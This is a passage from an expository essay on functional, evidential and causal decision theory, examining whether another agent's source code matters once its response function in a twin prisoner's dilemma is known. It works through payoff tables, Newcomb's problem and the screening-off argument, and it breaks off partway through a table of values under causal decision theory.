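# Does another agent's source code matter if its behaviour is known? The screening-off argument in functional decision theory and its critics

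## The prisoner's dilemma with a similar opponent, and three theories of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything relevant to the outcome. The usual method is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all accept this method but disagree about which probabilities to use. Their disagreement is sharpest when the outcome depends on another agent who thinks much as the chooser does.

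Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three theories. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers had by then been comparing for about forty years. Its defenders hold that once an agent knows how another agent would behave, she gains nothing from also knowing the other's source code. Source code here means the full internal procedure an agent uses to choose, whether the agent is a person or a program.

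All three theories apply to the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent, but the payoffs matter more than the story. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, once, with no chance to talk beforehand or retaliate afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares use these amounts:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
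| **Alice cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Alice $0, Bob $1,001,000 |
| **Alice defects** | Alice $1,001,000, Bob $0 | $1,000 each |

The dollars stand for utility, so Alice wants only to get more of them. If she cared about Bob, her payoffs would already include that.

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She is $1,000 better off defecting either way, so she does not need to guess what Bob will do. Decision theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. Bob faces the same payoffs and defects by the same argument, so each gets $1,000 when they could have had $1,000,000 each.

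But a dominance argument works only when the states it considers (pass or fail, Bob cooperates or Bob defects) are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he therefore should not study. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two relevant senses of "independent". A state is causally independent of an act if the act has no influence on it, and probabilistically independent if learning of the act would not change the state's probability. When Bob is a stranger about whom Alice knows nothing in particular, his choice is plausibly independent of hers in both senses, so she should defect.

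### The twin

In a variant of the dilemma, Bob is Alice's psychological twin. He reasons as she does, from the same considerations, and both of them know it. In the strictest version, he is an exact copy of her in an exact copy of her situation, so their choices are certain to match. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, credits the twin case to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Alice and Bob are still in separate rooms and their choices remain causally independent, but the choices are no longer probabilistically independent. If Alice learned that she was going to cooperate, she would learn that Bob was too.

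Many people who would defect against a stranger hesitate here, because two of the four outcomes in the table can no longer occur. Alice will not get $1,001,000 or $0. She will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so the dominance argument begins to look like a comparison with outcomes she knows will not happen. Leslie (1991) developed this idea by imagining an exact double in the other half of the universe. If I throw a stone, he throws a stone, so if I want a bird dead over there, I need only throw a stone over here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and conceded that it is not true causation, but maintained that it is just as good for getting things done.

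Sympathy may partly explain the pull towards cooperating. The online essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people are not entirely self-interested, and may find it harder to pretend they are when the person who suffers is literally themselves. Its author doubts that sympathy is the whole explanation. Sympathy cannot give Alice a reason to cooperate, given what the dollars stand for.

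Lewis was less tempted to cooperate than most. He would defect no matter how similar the players were or how sure they were of deciding alike, because Alice's defecting does not cause Bob to defect.

### Newcomb's problem

The twin case becomes Newcomb's problem if a predictor takes Bob's place. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was that she would one-box. Whatever the opaque box contains, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet one-boxers nearly always leave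 with $1,000,000, and two-boxers with $1,000.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In his version, a player cooperates by declining a thousand dollars, which puts a million in the other player's opaque box. Alice's payoffs are then exactly those in the table. She gets her million if and only if Bob declines his thousand, just as Newcomb's agent gets hers if and only if the predictor foresaw her declining. One way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and watch what it does, and a twin is a replica of this kind. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed that the two problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis against him.

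Polls on Newcomb's problem give some idea of how intuitions divide, although they concern choosing boxes rather than playing against a twin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* tabulates the answers of 1,071 philosophers, of whom 31% favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking both. Of the 48 decision theorists in the same table, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured both.

Lay opinion is less stable. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with opposite results. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants one-boxed, and in the second, 66.3% of 92 two-boxed. The second version of the story added that the machine bases its prediction on information it gathers about the player before the show, which makes it harder to imagine that the choice affects the earlier prediction. The experimenters think this explains most of the reversal. They may well be right, but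 they also changed the comprehension questions and the recruitment platform, and they excluded more than two-thirds of their recruits in each experiment. If they are right, some people favour one-boxing because they read a hidden causal link into the story.

### Three rules

Yudkowsky and Soares fit all three theories to one template. The value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*)

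where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*o*, supposing *a*) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does *a*. What separates the theories is how the agent should do the supposing.

**Evidential decision theory.** Choose the act that gives the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. Alice treats each act as a piece of news about herself and updates on it:

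V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. With an exact twin, Bob is certain to cooperate given that Alice cooperates and certain to defect given that she defects. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates. The division works only if she gives each act a positive probability. If she were certain that she would defect, she could not calculate the value of cooperating.

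**Causal decision theory.** Choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A barometer shows why anyone would want a second kind of supposition. When the air pressure falls, the column of mercury in a barometer drops, and shortly afterwards there is a storm; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes the example from Richard Jeffrey, who was himself an evidential decision theorist. Seeing the mercury low makes a storm more likely. Forcing the mercury down by hand does not. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, writes the second kind of supposition with an operator called *do*: set a variable to the chosen value, recompute everything that it causes, and leave the rest alone. CDT has several formulations, but with Pearl's operator the rule is

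V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(Act = *a*)) × U(*o*)

Bob's choice is not an effect of Alice's, so the probability *p* that he cooperates is the same under both suppositions. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p*, and defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is, so Alice defects. This is the dominance argument expressed as a calculation. Bob does the same calculation, and each of them gets $1,000.

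**Functional decision theory.** Choose the output of one's decision function that would have the best results wherever that function is computed. A decision function is the mapping from situations to choices that an agent's source code computes. Yudkowsky and Soares keep Pearl's operator but apply it one step further back, to the output of the function that produces the act. Write F for Alice's decision function and *x* for the situation she is in:

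V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarise the difference from CDT: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Bob is an exact twin, so his choice is also the value of F at *x*. When Alice supposes that F returns "cooperate", she supposes that both of them cooperate, which is worth $1,000,000. She cooperates because supposing that F returns "defect" means supposing that both defect, which is worth only $1,000.

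The same calculations apply to Newcomb's problem. Under EDT and FDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the chance that the opaque box is full.

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory of 2009 and a successor to Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory of 2010. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a common name for this family of theories, which treat a choice as settling the output of a computation.

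### Subjunctive dependence

Alice cooperates with her twin, Bob, under both EDT and FDT, but for different reasons. Under EDT, she cooperates because doing so is good evidence that Bob will too. Under FDT, she cooperates because she thinks Bob's choice depends on the same function as hers. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two processes whose results would vary together because they compute the same function.

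Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows the same, because the sum has only one answer and both machines work. This would hold even if the calculators had no shared history, for example if aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently built the second one on the far side of the universe. A stray cosmic ray could change a digit in either machine, which weakens the link without destroying it. The link between the agent and Newcomb's predictor, who errs 1% of the time, is similarly imperfect. She need not be a copy of the agent, but she has a fairly accurate model of the agent's decision function in her head.

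Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, a different display would have led her to write something different. Statistical correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

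FDT and EDT differ here over which correlations an agent may use. An evidential decision theorist may use any correlation between her act and Bob's that remains after she has accounted for everything she knows, whatever explains it. A functional decision theorist also has to ask whether Bob's choice would have been different if her own function had returned something else. The pink calculators illustrate the difference only weakly, since a single coincidence is hardly a correlation. A better test would be two calculators that are reliably the same colour because one factory paints them both. FDT would give the same answer, because a scribe who painted hers green would not change the colour of the other.

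Exact copies are also an easy case. The definition covers systems that compute the same function, but most people who resemble Alice compute a slightly different one. Soares and Levinstein want the choices of close approximations to vary together as well, and they acknowledge that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms that nobody has yet. They also acknowledge that F has only one value at *x*, so one of Alice's two suppositions must be logically impossible. Defenders of CDT give this difficulty great weight.

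### Source code, decision functions and screening off

Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, and agents can differ in the same way. Suppose that Alice's source code calculates what each act is worth and compares the totals, while another agent's looks up the situation in an enormous list and reads off the entry. If the two make the same choice in every situation, they have the same decision function despite their different source code. Anyone with the code can in principle work out the function by running it, but can't work out the code from the function, because many programs compute the same function. By the definition of subjunctive dependence, Bob could therefore be Alice's twin in the sense that matters for FDT even if his code is quite different from hers. Alice also doesn't choose which code to have under FDT. As Soares and Levinstein stress, the theory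 is a guide to which act to perform, and it makes suppositions about the algorithm's output only to compare acts.

The claim that Alice can ignore Bob's code rests on a notion from probability theory. A *screens off* B from C if, for someone who knows A, B gives no further information about C:

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A)

The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* expresses the same idea as conditional independence. If a sailor knows only that the mercury in a barometer has dropped, a storm becomes more likely given what she knows. If she already knows the air pressure, the mercury adds nothing, because the probability of a storm given low pressure and low mercury equals its probability given low pressure alone. The pressure therefore screens off the barometer from the storm. Low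 mercury and storms are still correlated overall, and the barometer remains useful to anyone who doesn't know the pressure. It may also tell a sailor who does know the pressure about other things, such as whether the instrument works. In the argument about source code, Bob's behaviour corresponds to the air pressure, his code to the mercury, and Alice's payoff to the storm.

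## The argument that only the other agent's behaviour matters

Soares posted online some notes on decision theory that he had written for the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A reader asked whether Alice should cooperate with an opponent, Bob, whose decision algorithm is different from hers but whose outputs are strongly correlated with hers.

The first two people to answer wanted more information. One took "strongly correlated" to mean that the algorithms agree on most of the inputs they could receive. Alice can learn almost nothing about this input from that alone, since an alien could agree with her about every sum and chess position but disagree about every prisoner's dilemma. She would have better reason to cooperate if she knew that they agreed in most situations like this one, and that Bob was in the same situation. The other said that Alice's choice depends on Bob's algorithm. For example,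 if he follows CDT, he will defect whatever Alice does, so an LDT agent will defect against him.

The reader then gave a more specific case, in which Bob runs "AlienDT". Alice knows only that it is a completely different algorithm from hers and that, in the problem at hand, it gives the same output as hers with some high probability, say 0.9. The reader thought that Alice should definitely cooperate, but could not see how a "logi-causalist" theory would lead her to do so. The term comes from a disagreement among people sympathetic to FDT. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) contrasts "logi-causalist counterfactuals" with "logical conditional probability". With logi-causalist counterfactuals, Alice supposes that her function returned something else and traces the consequences, much as Pearl's *do* operator traces the effects of an act. With logical conditional probability,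 she treats her function's output as evidence and conditions on it. The logi-causalist approach looks unpromising against AlienDT, because if Bob's algorithm has nothing to do with hers, supposing a different output from hers seems to leave his unchanged.

A defender of LDT replied with a two-stage story. In the first stage, Alice follows LDT, Bob runs the alien algorithm, and they swap source code before they play. Alice verifies that Bob's code, given her own code as input, does whatever she does. (Causal decision theorists could object here, because the input is her code and not her act.) Either both will cooperate or both will defect, and she prefers the first, so she cooperates. In the second stage, she can't see Bob's code but is confident for some other reason that he would behave this way, and she still cooperates. Reading his code was one way to learn what he would do if she cooperated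 and what he would do if she defected. That was all she needed to know, because nothing else about him can affect her payoff.

Soares argues the same way about the twin case. He denies that LDT agents choose a dominated act, because he thinks the outcome in which Alice defects and her twin cooperates should not be in the table.

The reader who had asked about AlienDT was not satisfied. Two algorithms that agree only by coincidence do not seem to be subjunctively dependent in the sense FDT's papers define, and agents who follow the standard theories also ask what Bob would do.

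### Why "functional"

The defender who told the story about Alice and Bob also said they had proposed the name "functional decision theory" over "algorithmic decision theory" when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the theory was developed, was discussing names. They did so because of cases like AlienDT, since "algorithmic" suggests that Bob must go through the same steps as Alice, while "functional" suggests only that he must produce the same outputs.

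MIRI had other reasons for choosing the name too. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), Rob Bensinger recalls that the obvious alternative, "updateless decision theory", seemed less likely to catch on and had come to mean several different things. In the same conversation, the theory's supporters still use "algorithm" as their everyday word. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, describes the heart of FDT as the idea that an agent should identify with her algorithm and not with a physical object. When Carlsmith summed this up as evaluating one's algorithm, Garrabrant's colleague Abram Demski accepted the idea but not quite the summary, because Alice can't change her whole algorithm and there is little point in evaluating alternatives to it. She does control her policy, which Demski explains as roughly the mapping from inputs to outputs that her algorithm implements. That is close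 to what Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision function, and it applies to Bob as well as to Alice.

### The argument in numbered steps

A stands for Alice's act, B for Bob's act, S for Bob's source code and U for Alice's utility. Bob's response function, R, gives his act for each of Alice's possible acts.

1. Alice's utility depends only on the two acts, so U = u(A, B).
2. Bob's code affects his act only through his response function, so B = R(A).
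3. Someone who knows A and R can therefore work out B, and from A and B can work out U.
4. For that person, learning S changes nothing:

P(U | A, R, S) = P(U | A, R)

This is the screening-off equation from the barometer case, except that Alice's own act now appears among the things known. It has to, because R is a rule and yields an act of Bob's only for a given act of hers. Alice can now value her acts without mentioning the code:

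V(*a*) = Σ P(R) × u(*a*, R(*a*))

where the sum runs over the response functions that Bob might have.

The derivation is valid and close to trivial, so a critic has to find fault with a premise or with what the argument leaves out. Premise 1 holds here because Alice cares only about her dollars and will never meet Bob again. It would fail if she also cared how Bob decided, for instance if she enjoyed cooperating with kind people more than with calculating ones. It would also fail if they were going to play a different game tomorrow, because she could work out how Bob will play it from his code, but perhaps not from his response function for today's game.

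Premise 2 assumes that there is a fact about what Bob would do in response to each of Alice's acts, including the one she will not perform, even though it looks like a definition. CDT, EDT and FDT have different accounts of such facts, and the four steps give no reason to prefer one of them. The premise can also cover a Bob who tosses coins, provided R gives his probability of cooperating instead of an act.

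The argument also needs Alice to know Bob's whole response function, not just what he will in fact do. Suppose she learns only that Bob will cooperate. She would gain $1,000 by defecting if he always cooperates, but lose $999,000 if he matches her choice. She could learn which from his code, so only his response function, and not his act alone, screens off his code from her payoff on the supposition that she defects. When a functional decision theorist claims that only Bob's behaviour matters, "behaviour" has to include what he would have done if she had chosen differently.

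### Four ways Bob might respond

Alice and Bob each have two acts, so Bob has only four possible response functions if he doesn't randomise. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, these functions compare as follows.

| Bob's response function | If Alice cooperates, Bob | If Alice defects, Bob | What Alice gains by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | cooperates | cooperates | −$1,000 |
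| **Always defect** | defects | defects | −$1,000 |
| **Match** | cooperates | defects | +$999,000 |
| **Mismatch** | defects | cooperates | −$1,001,000 |

Alice usually won't know which function Bob has. Let *c*, *d*, *m* and *x* be her probabilities for the four rows, from top to bottom, so that *c* + *d* + *m* + *x* = 1. Assume also that these probabilities don't change when she supposes that she will cooperate or defect. An evidential decision theorist would want to include any such change, and the sum would then be different.

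If Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates in the "always cooperate" and "match" rows, so

V(cooperate) = 1,000,000(*c* + *m*)

If she defects, he cooperates in the "always cooperate" and "mismatch" rows and defects in the other two, so

V(defect) = 1,001,000(*c* + *x*) + 1,000(*d* + *m*)

Subtract the second from the first, and use the fact that the four probabilities add up to 1:

V(cooperate) − V(defect) = 1,000,000(*m* − *x*) − 1,000

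Alice should therefore cooperate exactly when

P(match) − P(mismatch) > 0.001

Cooperating costs Alice $1,000 whatever Bob does. Bob's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her, and her cooperating raises its probability from *c* + *x* to *c* + *m*. She should therefore cooperate if *m* − *x* is greater than 0.001.

How the remaining probability divides between "always cooperate" and "always defect" makes no difference. Suppose Alice is 99.8% sure that Bob's choice would be the same whatever she did, and gives the other 0.2% to "match". She expects to be $1,000 better off by cooperating, whether she thinks the unresponsive Bob would always cooperate or always defect. If she instead gives "match" and "mismatch" 30% each, she should defect, although Bob is now more likely than not to be responsive. An ordinary stranger is similar. He may well cooperate, but Alice has no reason to think he is more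 likely to match her choice than to do the opposite, so *m* − *x* is about zero.

The table can also be used to answer the question about AlienDT, once the 0.9 is defined. Suppose it means that Bob's act has a 90% chance of matching Alice's whether she cooperates or defects. If she cooperates, their acts agree in the "always cooperate" and "match" rows, so *c* + *m* = 0.9. If she defects, they agree in the "always defect" and "match" rows, so *d* + *m* = 0.9. Adding these gives *c* + *d* + 2*m* = 1.8, and since *c* + *d* = 1 − *m* − *x*, *m* − *x* = 0.8, which is 800 times the threshold. Alice therefore expects to do $799,000 better by cooperating, and she can work this out without knowing any of the four probabilities individually.

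But 0.9 might instead be the overall chance that the two acts agree. Suppose that Bob always defects and that Alice, before deliberating, thinks she is 90% likely to defect. Their acts then have a 90% chance of agreeing, yet she should defect. The reader's verdict that Alice should cooperate follows from the first reading but not the second. The original wording ("some high probability", in a given problem) fits either.

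### Two Bobs with the same response function

Two versions of Bob can run different code and still respond to Alice in the same way. Suppose that Bob receives Alice's code and can predict from it what she will do. The first Bob is a mimic, who does whatever he predicts Alice will do, and his code contains nothing about money. The second Bob hates inequality. He works out what both players would get from each of his acts and picks the act that leaves them closest to equal. If he predicts that Alice will cooperate, he cooperates, because that gives them $1,000,000 each, while defecting would give him $1,001,000 and her nothing. If he predicts that she will defect, he defects too, because that gives them $1,000 each, while cooperating would give him nothing and her $1,001,000.

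The mimic and the egalitarian have very different code but the same response function, "match". Against either of them, Alice gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. If she already knows that Bob matches, learning which of the two he is doesn't help her choose.

Reading Bob's code would help Alice with other choices. Suppose the organisers raise her reward for mutual cooperation to $3,000,000 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The mimic still matches her choice. The egalitarian doesn't, because if Alice cooperates, cooperating would leave him $2,000,000 behind her, while defecting would put him only $1,001,000 ahead. He now defects whatever she does, so she should cooperate with the mimic and defect against the egalitarian. The two Bobs have the same response function in the original game but different decision functions. Alice can ignore Bob's code only if she knows his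 response function for the game she is playing.

### How much the two agents must have in common

These two Bobs match Alice by predicting her, though neither is much like her. Soares is more interested in agents who match because they reason alike, and in how alike they must be. Carlsmith had imagined a distant copy of himself who repeats everything he does, down to the pictures he draws. Soares agrees that only a copy of Carlsmith's entire mind would draw the same demon kitten eating a windmill, but argues that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only a second instance of the decision procedure, which is far smaller than a mind. He imagines a predictor, Omicron, who has no idea what a person will draw but can easily tell whether she will take one box in Newcomb's problem.

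Soares's main example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. A stag is worth more, but it takes both hunters to catch one, while either can catch a hare alone. Each therefore does best to hunt stag if the other will, and hare if not. Soares imagines himself and Carlsmith on opposite sides of a room, facing a game that simple arithmetic shows to be a stag hunt. Both notice this, do the same utility calculation, add a little reasoning about the other player, and come to the same conclusion. Soares argues that the calculation controls both men's acts and that neither man controls the other's.

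Soares supports this with a contrasting case in which he and Carlsmith each have to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures are identical. They might both try for something obvious, but Soares expects them to fail to match, because Carlsmith's choice of picture depends on details of Carlsmith that Soares lacks. Carlsmith found the stag hunt helpful, but he could still imagine feeling that his own choice gave him some control over what a good enough predictor of him would do. He suspected that this part of the disagreement was about which words to use.

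A shared calculation is a reason to put weight on "match" in the table, because if the calculation had come out the other way, both men would have hunted hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice doesn't need to put much weight on "match". If she can rule out "mismatch", a little over one chance in a thousand that Bob's choice comes from the same calculation as hers is enough.

The stag hunt doesn't quite apply to AlienDT. Soares and Carlsmith do the same calculation, whereas the alien is stipulated to do something completely different that probably gives the same answer. A functional decision theorist could hold that the alien computes the same function by another route, like a calculator with a different design, or that it predicts Alice, as the mimic does. If neither is true, it is hard to see what would justify the theorist in giving weight to "match" and not to the two unresponsive rows.

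It is also hard to say exactly where the shared part of two minds begins and ends. One respondent to Soares's notes objected that "the decision algorithm" has no fixed boundary, because it is unclear what the algorithm already knows and what it should receive as input. The respondent suggested starting from the two agents' common knowledge about each other. The reasoning they can build on that knowledge is a single procedure, an "adjudicator", which each can let influence their actions. This has an advantage when Bob is an alien, because he and Alice could have some common knowledge of each other without either knowing the other's full algorithm, and the adjudicator need not be the algorithm that either of them started with.

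In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead raised a practical version of the problem by asking how a voter would estimate the number of extra votes her decision brings to her candidate in a presidential election. Demski answered that he would ask how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, which he recognised as EDT's answer. He doubted that the correlation would often matter. If unusual ideas about decision theory play a large part in how she votes, very few other voters are deciding the way she is, and she should mostly act as though she had one vote. His point fits Soares's contrast between the hunt and the drawing, because the more a choice depends on things peculiar to one agent, the fewer other agents' choices will vary with it.

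### Whether an input-output map is enough

So far the argument has represented Bob only by a map from inputs to outputs. The main question in a 2017 online discussion of FDT was whether this is adequate. The discussion began with the complaint that two functions can be correlated without being equivalent, while FDT, as it then stood, recognised only equivalence. One participant asked whether uncertainty could fill this gap. Alice might be unsure whether Bob's function is the same as hers or, more generally, which input-output map he has. The probabilities *c*, *d*, *m* and *x* are a small example of the second kind of uncertainty.

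The reply to this suggestion conceded part of it. If Alice faces a black-box predictor, only the correlation between its prediction and her choice matters. But input-output maps don't explain how she should form her beliefs about that correlation. People seem to learn about a predictor by considering various computations it might be running and revising their probabilities for each as they watch it. Input-output maps also don't help much in working out how far two agents are logically dependent on each other. For both reasons, the reply concluded that it would be more fruitful to represent agents as computations.

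To illustrate the first reason, suppose a device has returned 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The list is consistent with any output for 4, but most people would expect 16, because squaring is a simple procedure that would have produced the list. Alice is in the same position if she has watched Bob match a hundred opponents under the original payoffs and now has to play him under the new ones, with $3,000,000 for her if both cooperate. His record fits the mimic and the egalitarian equally well. To predict his move, she has to consider what kind of procedure might have produced that record, which is a question about his code.

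The second, related reason is that Alice's and Bob's past choices can agree every time whether they come from the same calculation or from two unrelated habits that happen to coincide. Under FDT, Alice needs to know which it is before she can put weight on "match".

The screening-off equation applies to someone who already knows R, so none of this contradicts it. For someone who doesn't know R, S can be excellent evidence about it, just as the barometer is useful to a sailor who doesn't know the air pressure. The defender of LDT allowed for this by letting Alice be confident "for some other reason", and she could become confident in several ways without reading any code. In the AlienDT case, she gets the figure of 0.9 from the question. If she had to estimate it herself, she would probably start by considering how the alien thinks.

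## The objection that standard decision theories already do the same

The reader who had asked about AlienDT replied to the defender of LDT that the case does not look like subjunctive dependence. The reader added that agents who follow any standard decision theory also ask how Bob would behave if they did X or Y, and that the whole debate in decision theory is about what those questions mean.

The reply about subjunctive dependence is fair to AlienDT but not to the defender's Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares require the other agent to compute the same function as Alice. A completely different algorithm could do that, but the reader specified only a high probability of the same output, which coincidence could also produce. The defender's Bob takes Alice's code as input and does whatever she does. Alice has to verify this before she chooses, when she can't yet compare her act with his, so she has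 to verify that he would follow her either way. FDT requires this kind of dependence, and it remains in the second stage of the story, when she can no longer see his code. The defender therefore answered a question about a Bob who depends on Alice, when the reader had asked what she should do if nobody has told her whether he does.

The reply about standard theories matters more because, if it is right, the screening-off argument gives Alice no reason to prefer FDT to its rivals. The reply describes the older literature well. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, who held that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. Bonanno also quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought a player must consider what others would do if she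 acted differently. The defender of LDT has Alice ask almost the same question about Bob.

### One formula and several kinds of supposition

All three theories fit the template V(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*). Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, calls theories of this form "suppositional". Each has a supposition function, which takes the agent's probabilities and an act and returns the probabilities she should use to evaluate that act. Elga requires only that the result be a probability function that gives the act probability 1. The formula is ordinary teaching material. *Lecture 3*, from a summer school in Munich, labels it "neutral" and lists more specific versions underneath.

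Elga credits this way of unifying the theories to the philosopher James Joyce. In *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, Joyce (1999) argues that evidential and causal decision theorists agree about value. Both evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it, but they use different kinds of supposition. Evidential decision theorists use indicative supposition, in which the agent provisionally accepts that she does *a*, keeps all her views about what is evidence for what, and never has to give up anything she is certain of. Causal decision theorists use subjunctive supposition and ask what would happen if she were to do *a*.

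Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she did pick up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If she were to pick up the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

In symbols, the evidential version uses the conditional probability P(*o* | *a*). Gibbard and Harper's causal version, as Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents it, uses the probability of a counterfactual:

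P(*a* □→ *o*)

The boxed arrow means "if the agent were to do *a*, *o* would result". David Lewis's causal version, from 1981, uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis *K* specifies in full how the agent's act would causally affect whatever she cares about. She works out the probability of *o* under each hypothesis and weights it by how likely the hypothesis is:

Σ P(*K*) × P(*o* | *a* and *K*)

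The screening-off argument ended with nearly the same rule. Alice cares only about her payoff, which depends on the two acts, so a dependency hypothesis for her game only has to specify what Bob would do if she cooperated and what he would do if she defected. That is a response function. Replacing *K* with R turns Lewis's rule into V(*a*) = Σ P(R) × u(*a*, R(*a*)). Lewis adds only the requirement that the responses be causal. Since Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, built his theory on the same sum, it is hard to see how the advice to consider Bob's response function and ignore what lies behind it could count against CDT.

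Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT resembles the standard theories. They quote Joyce on the form the theories share and call FDT a cousin of CDT that differs only in its constraints on what the agent thinks would happen if she acted or observed differently.

Elga uses two cases to prove that the common form doesn't fit every pattern of choices. If it did, it would mean little that the theories share it. In the first case, an agent thinks that a certain deterministic physics is probably true, and she can bet on it by raising her hand or against it by keeping her hand down. In the second, her beliefs are the same, but she gets a small prize for keeping her hand down and a large one if the state of the world in 1900, together with that physics, implies that she raises it. She can't influence the physics or the state of the world in 1900, so people attracted to CDT will want her to raise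 her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second. No supposition function can give both answers for prizes of every size. Some causal decision theorists may abandon the common form for this reason, in which case the reader's "all" would be slightly too strong.

### Screening off under every reading

Suppose that Alice does *a*, in whichever sense of "suppose" she prefers. On that supposition she is certain to do *a*. If Bob's response function is R, his act is R(*a*) and her utility is u(*a*, R(*a*)), and his source code S has nothing left to add:

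P(U | R and S, supposing *a*) = P(U | R, supposing *a*)

The equation follows from the two premises of the original argument alone. It holds whether Alice supposes her act by conditioning on it, by intervening on it, or by intervening on the output of her decision function. A causal decision theorist can agree that Bob's code is irrelevant once she knows how he would respond, and still defect against her twin.

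The value of an act is then

V(*a*) = Σ P(R, supposing *a*) × u(*a*, R(*a*))

This is more general than the earlier formula, which assumed that the probabilities of Bob's response functions stay the same whichever act Alice considers. The three theories differ over which response functions can have nonzero probability and whether those probabilities can depend on which act she considers.

Under CDT, if Bob can't observe Alice, only "always cooperate" and "always defect" have any probability, and their probabilities do not depend on what she does. Kment explains how the counterfactual version of CDT usually produces this result. To evaluate "if Alice were to cooperate", Alice considers the possible worlds in which she cooperates that are most like the actual world. Those worlds have the same past as the actual world until she acts, or until shortly before. Nothing she does reaches Bob's room,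 so in those worlds Bob does whatever he actually does.

An evidential decision theorist can use the same two response functions, but lets their probabilities change. If Alice supposes that she cooperates, she becomes more confident that Bob is an "always cooperate" player, even if she is certain that he isn't responding to her. Under FDT, the probabilities stay fixed, but "match" may get some of the probability when Bob's choice is logically linked to the output of Alice's function.

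### AlienDT at 0.9

Take the reading of the AlienDT case on which Bob's act has a 90% chance of matching Alice's whether she cooperates or defects. Under EDT,

V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(defect) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Alice cooperates, because cooperating beats defecting by $799,000. The table of four response functions gave the same margin, but entirely because Bob might respond to her. Here the advantage can come entirely from what her act reveals about a Bob who doesn't respond.

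Under CDT, Alice uses a single probability that Bob cooperates to evaluate both acts. The figure of 0.9 affects that probability. If she thinks she will cooperate with probability *k*, her probability that Bob cooperates is 0.9*k* + 0.1(1 − *k*), or 0.1 + 0.8*k*.

| Alice's probability that she will cooperate | Probability that Bob cooperates | Value of cooperating under CDT | Value of defecting under CDT |
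|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
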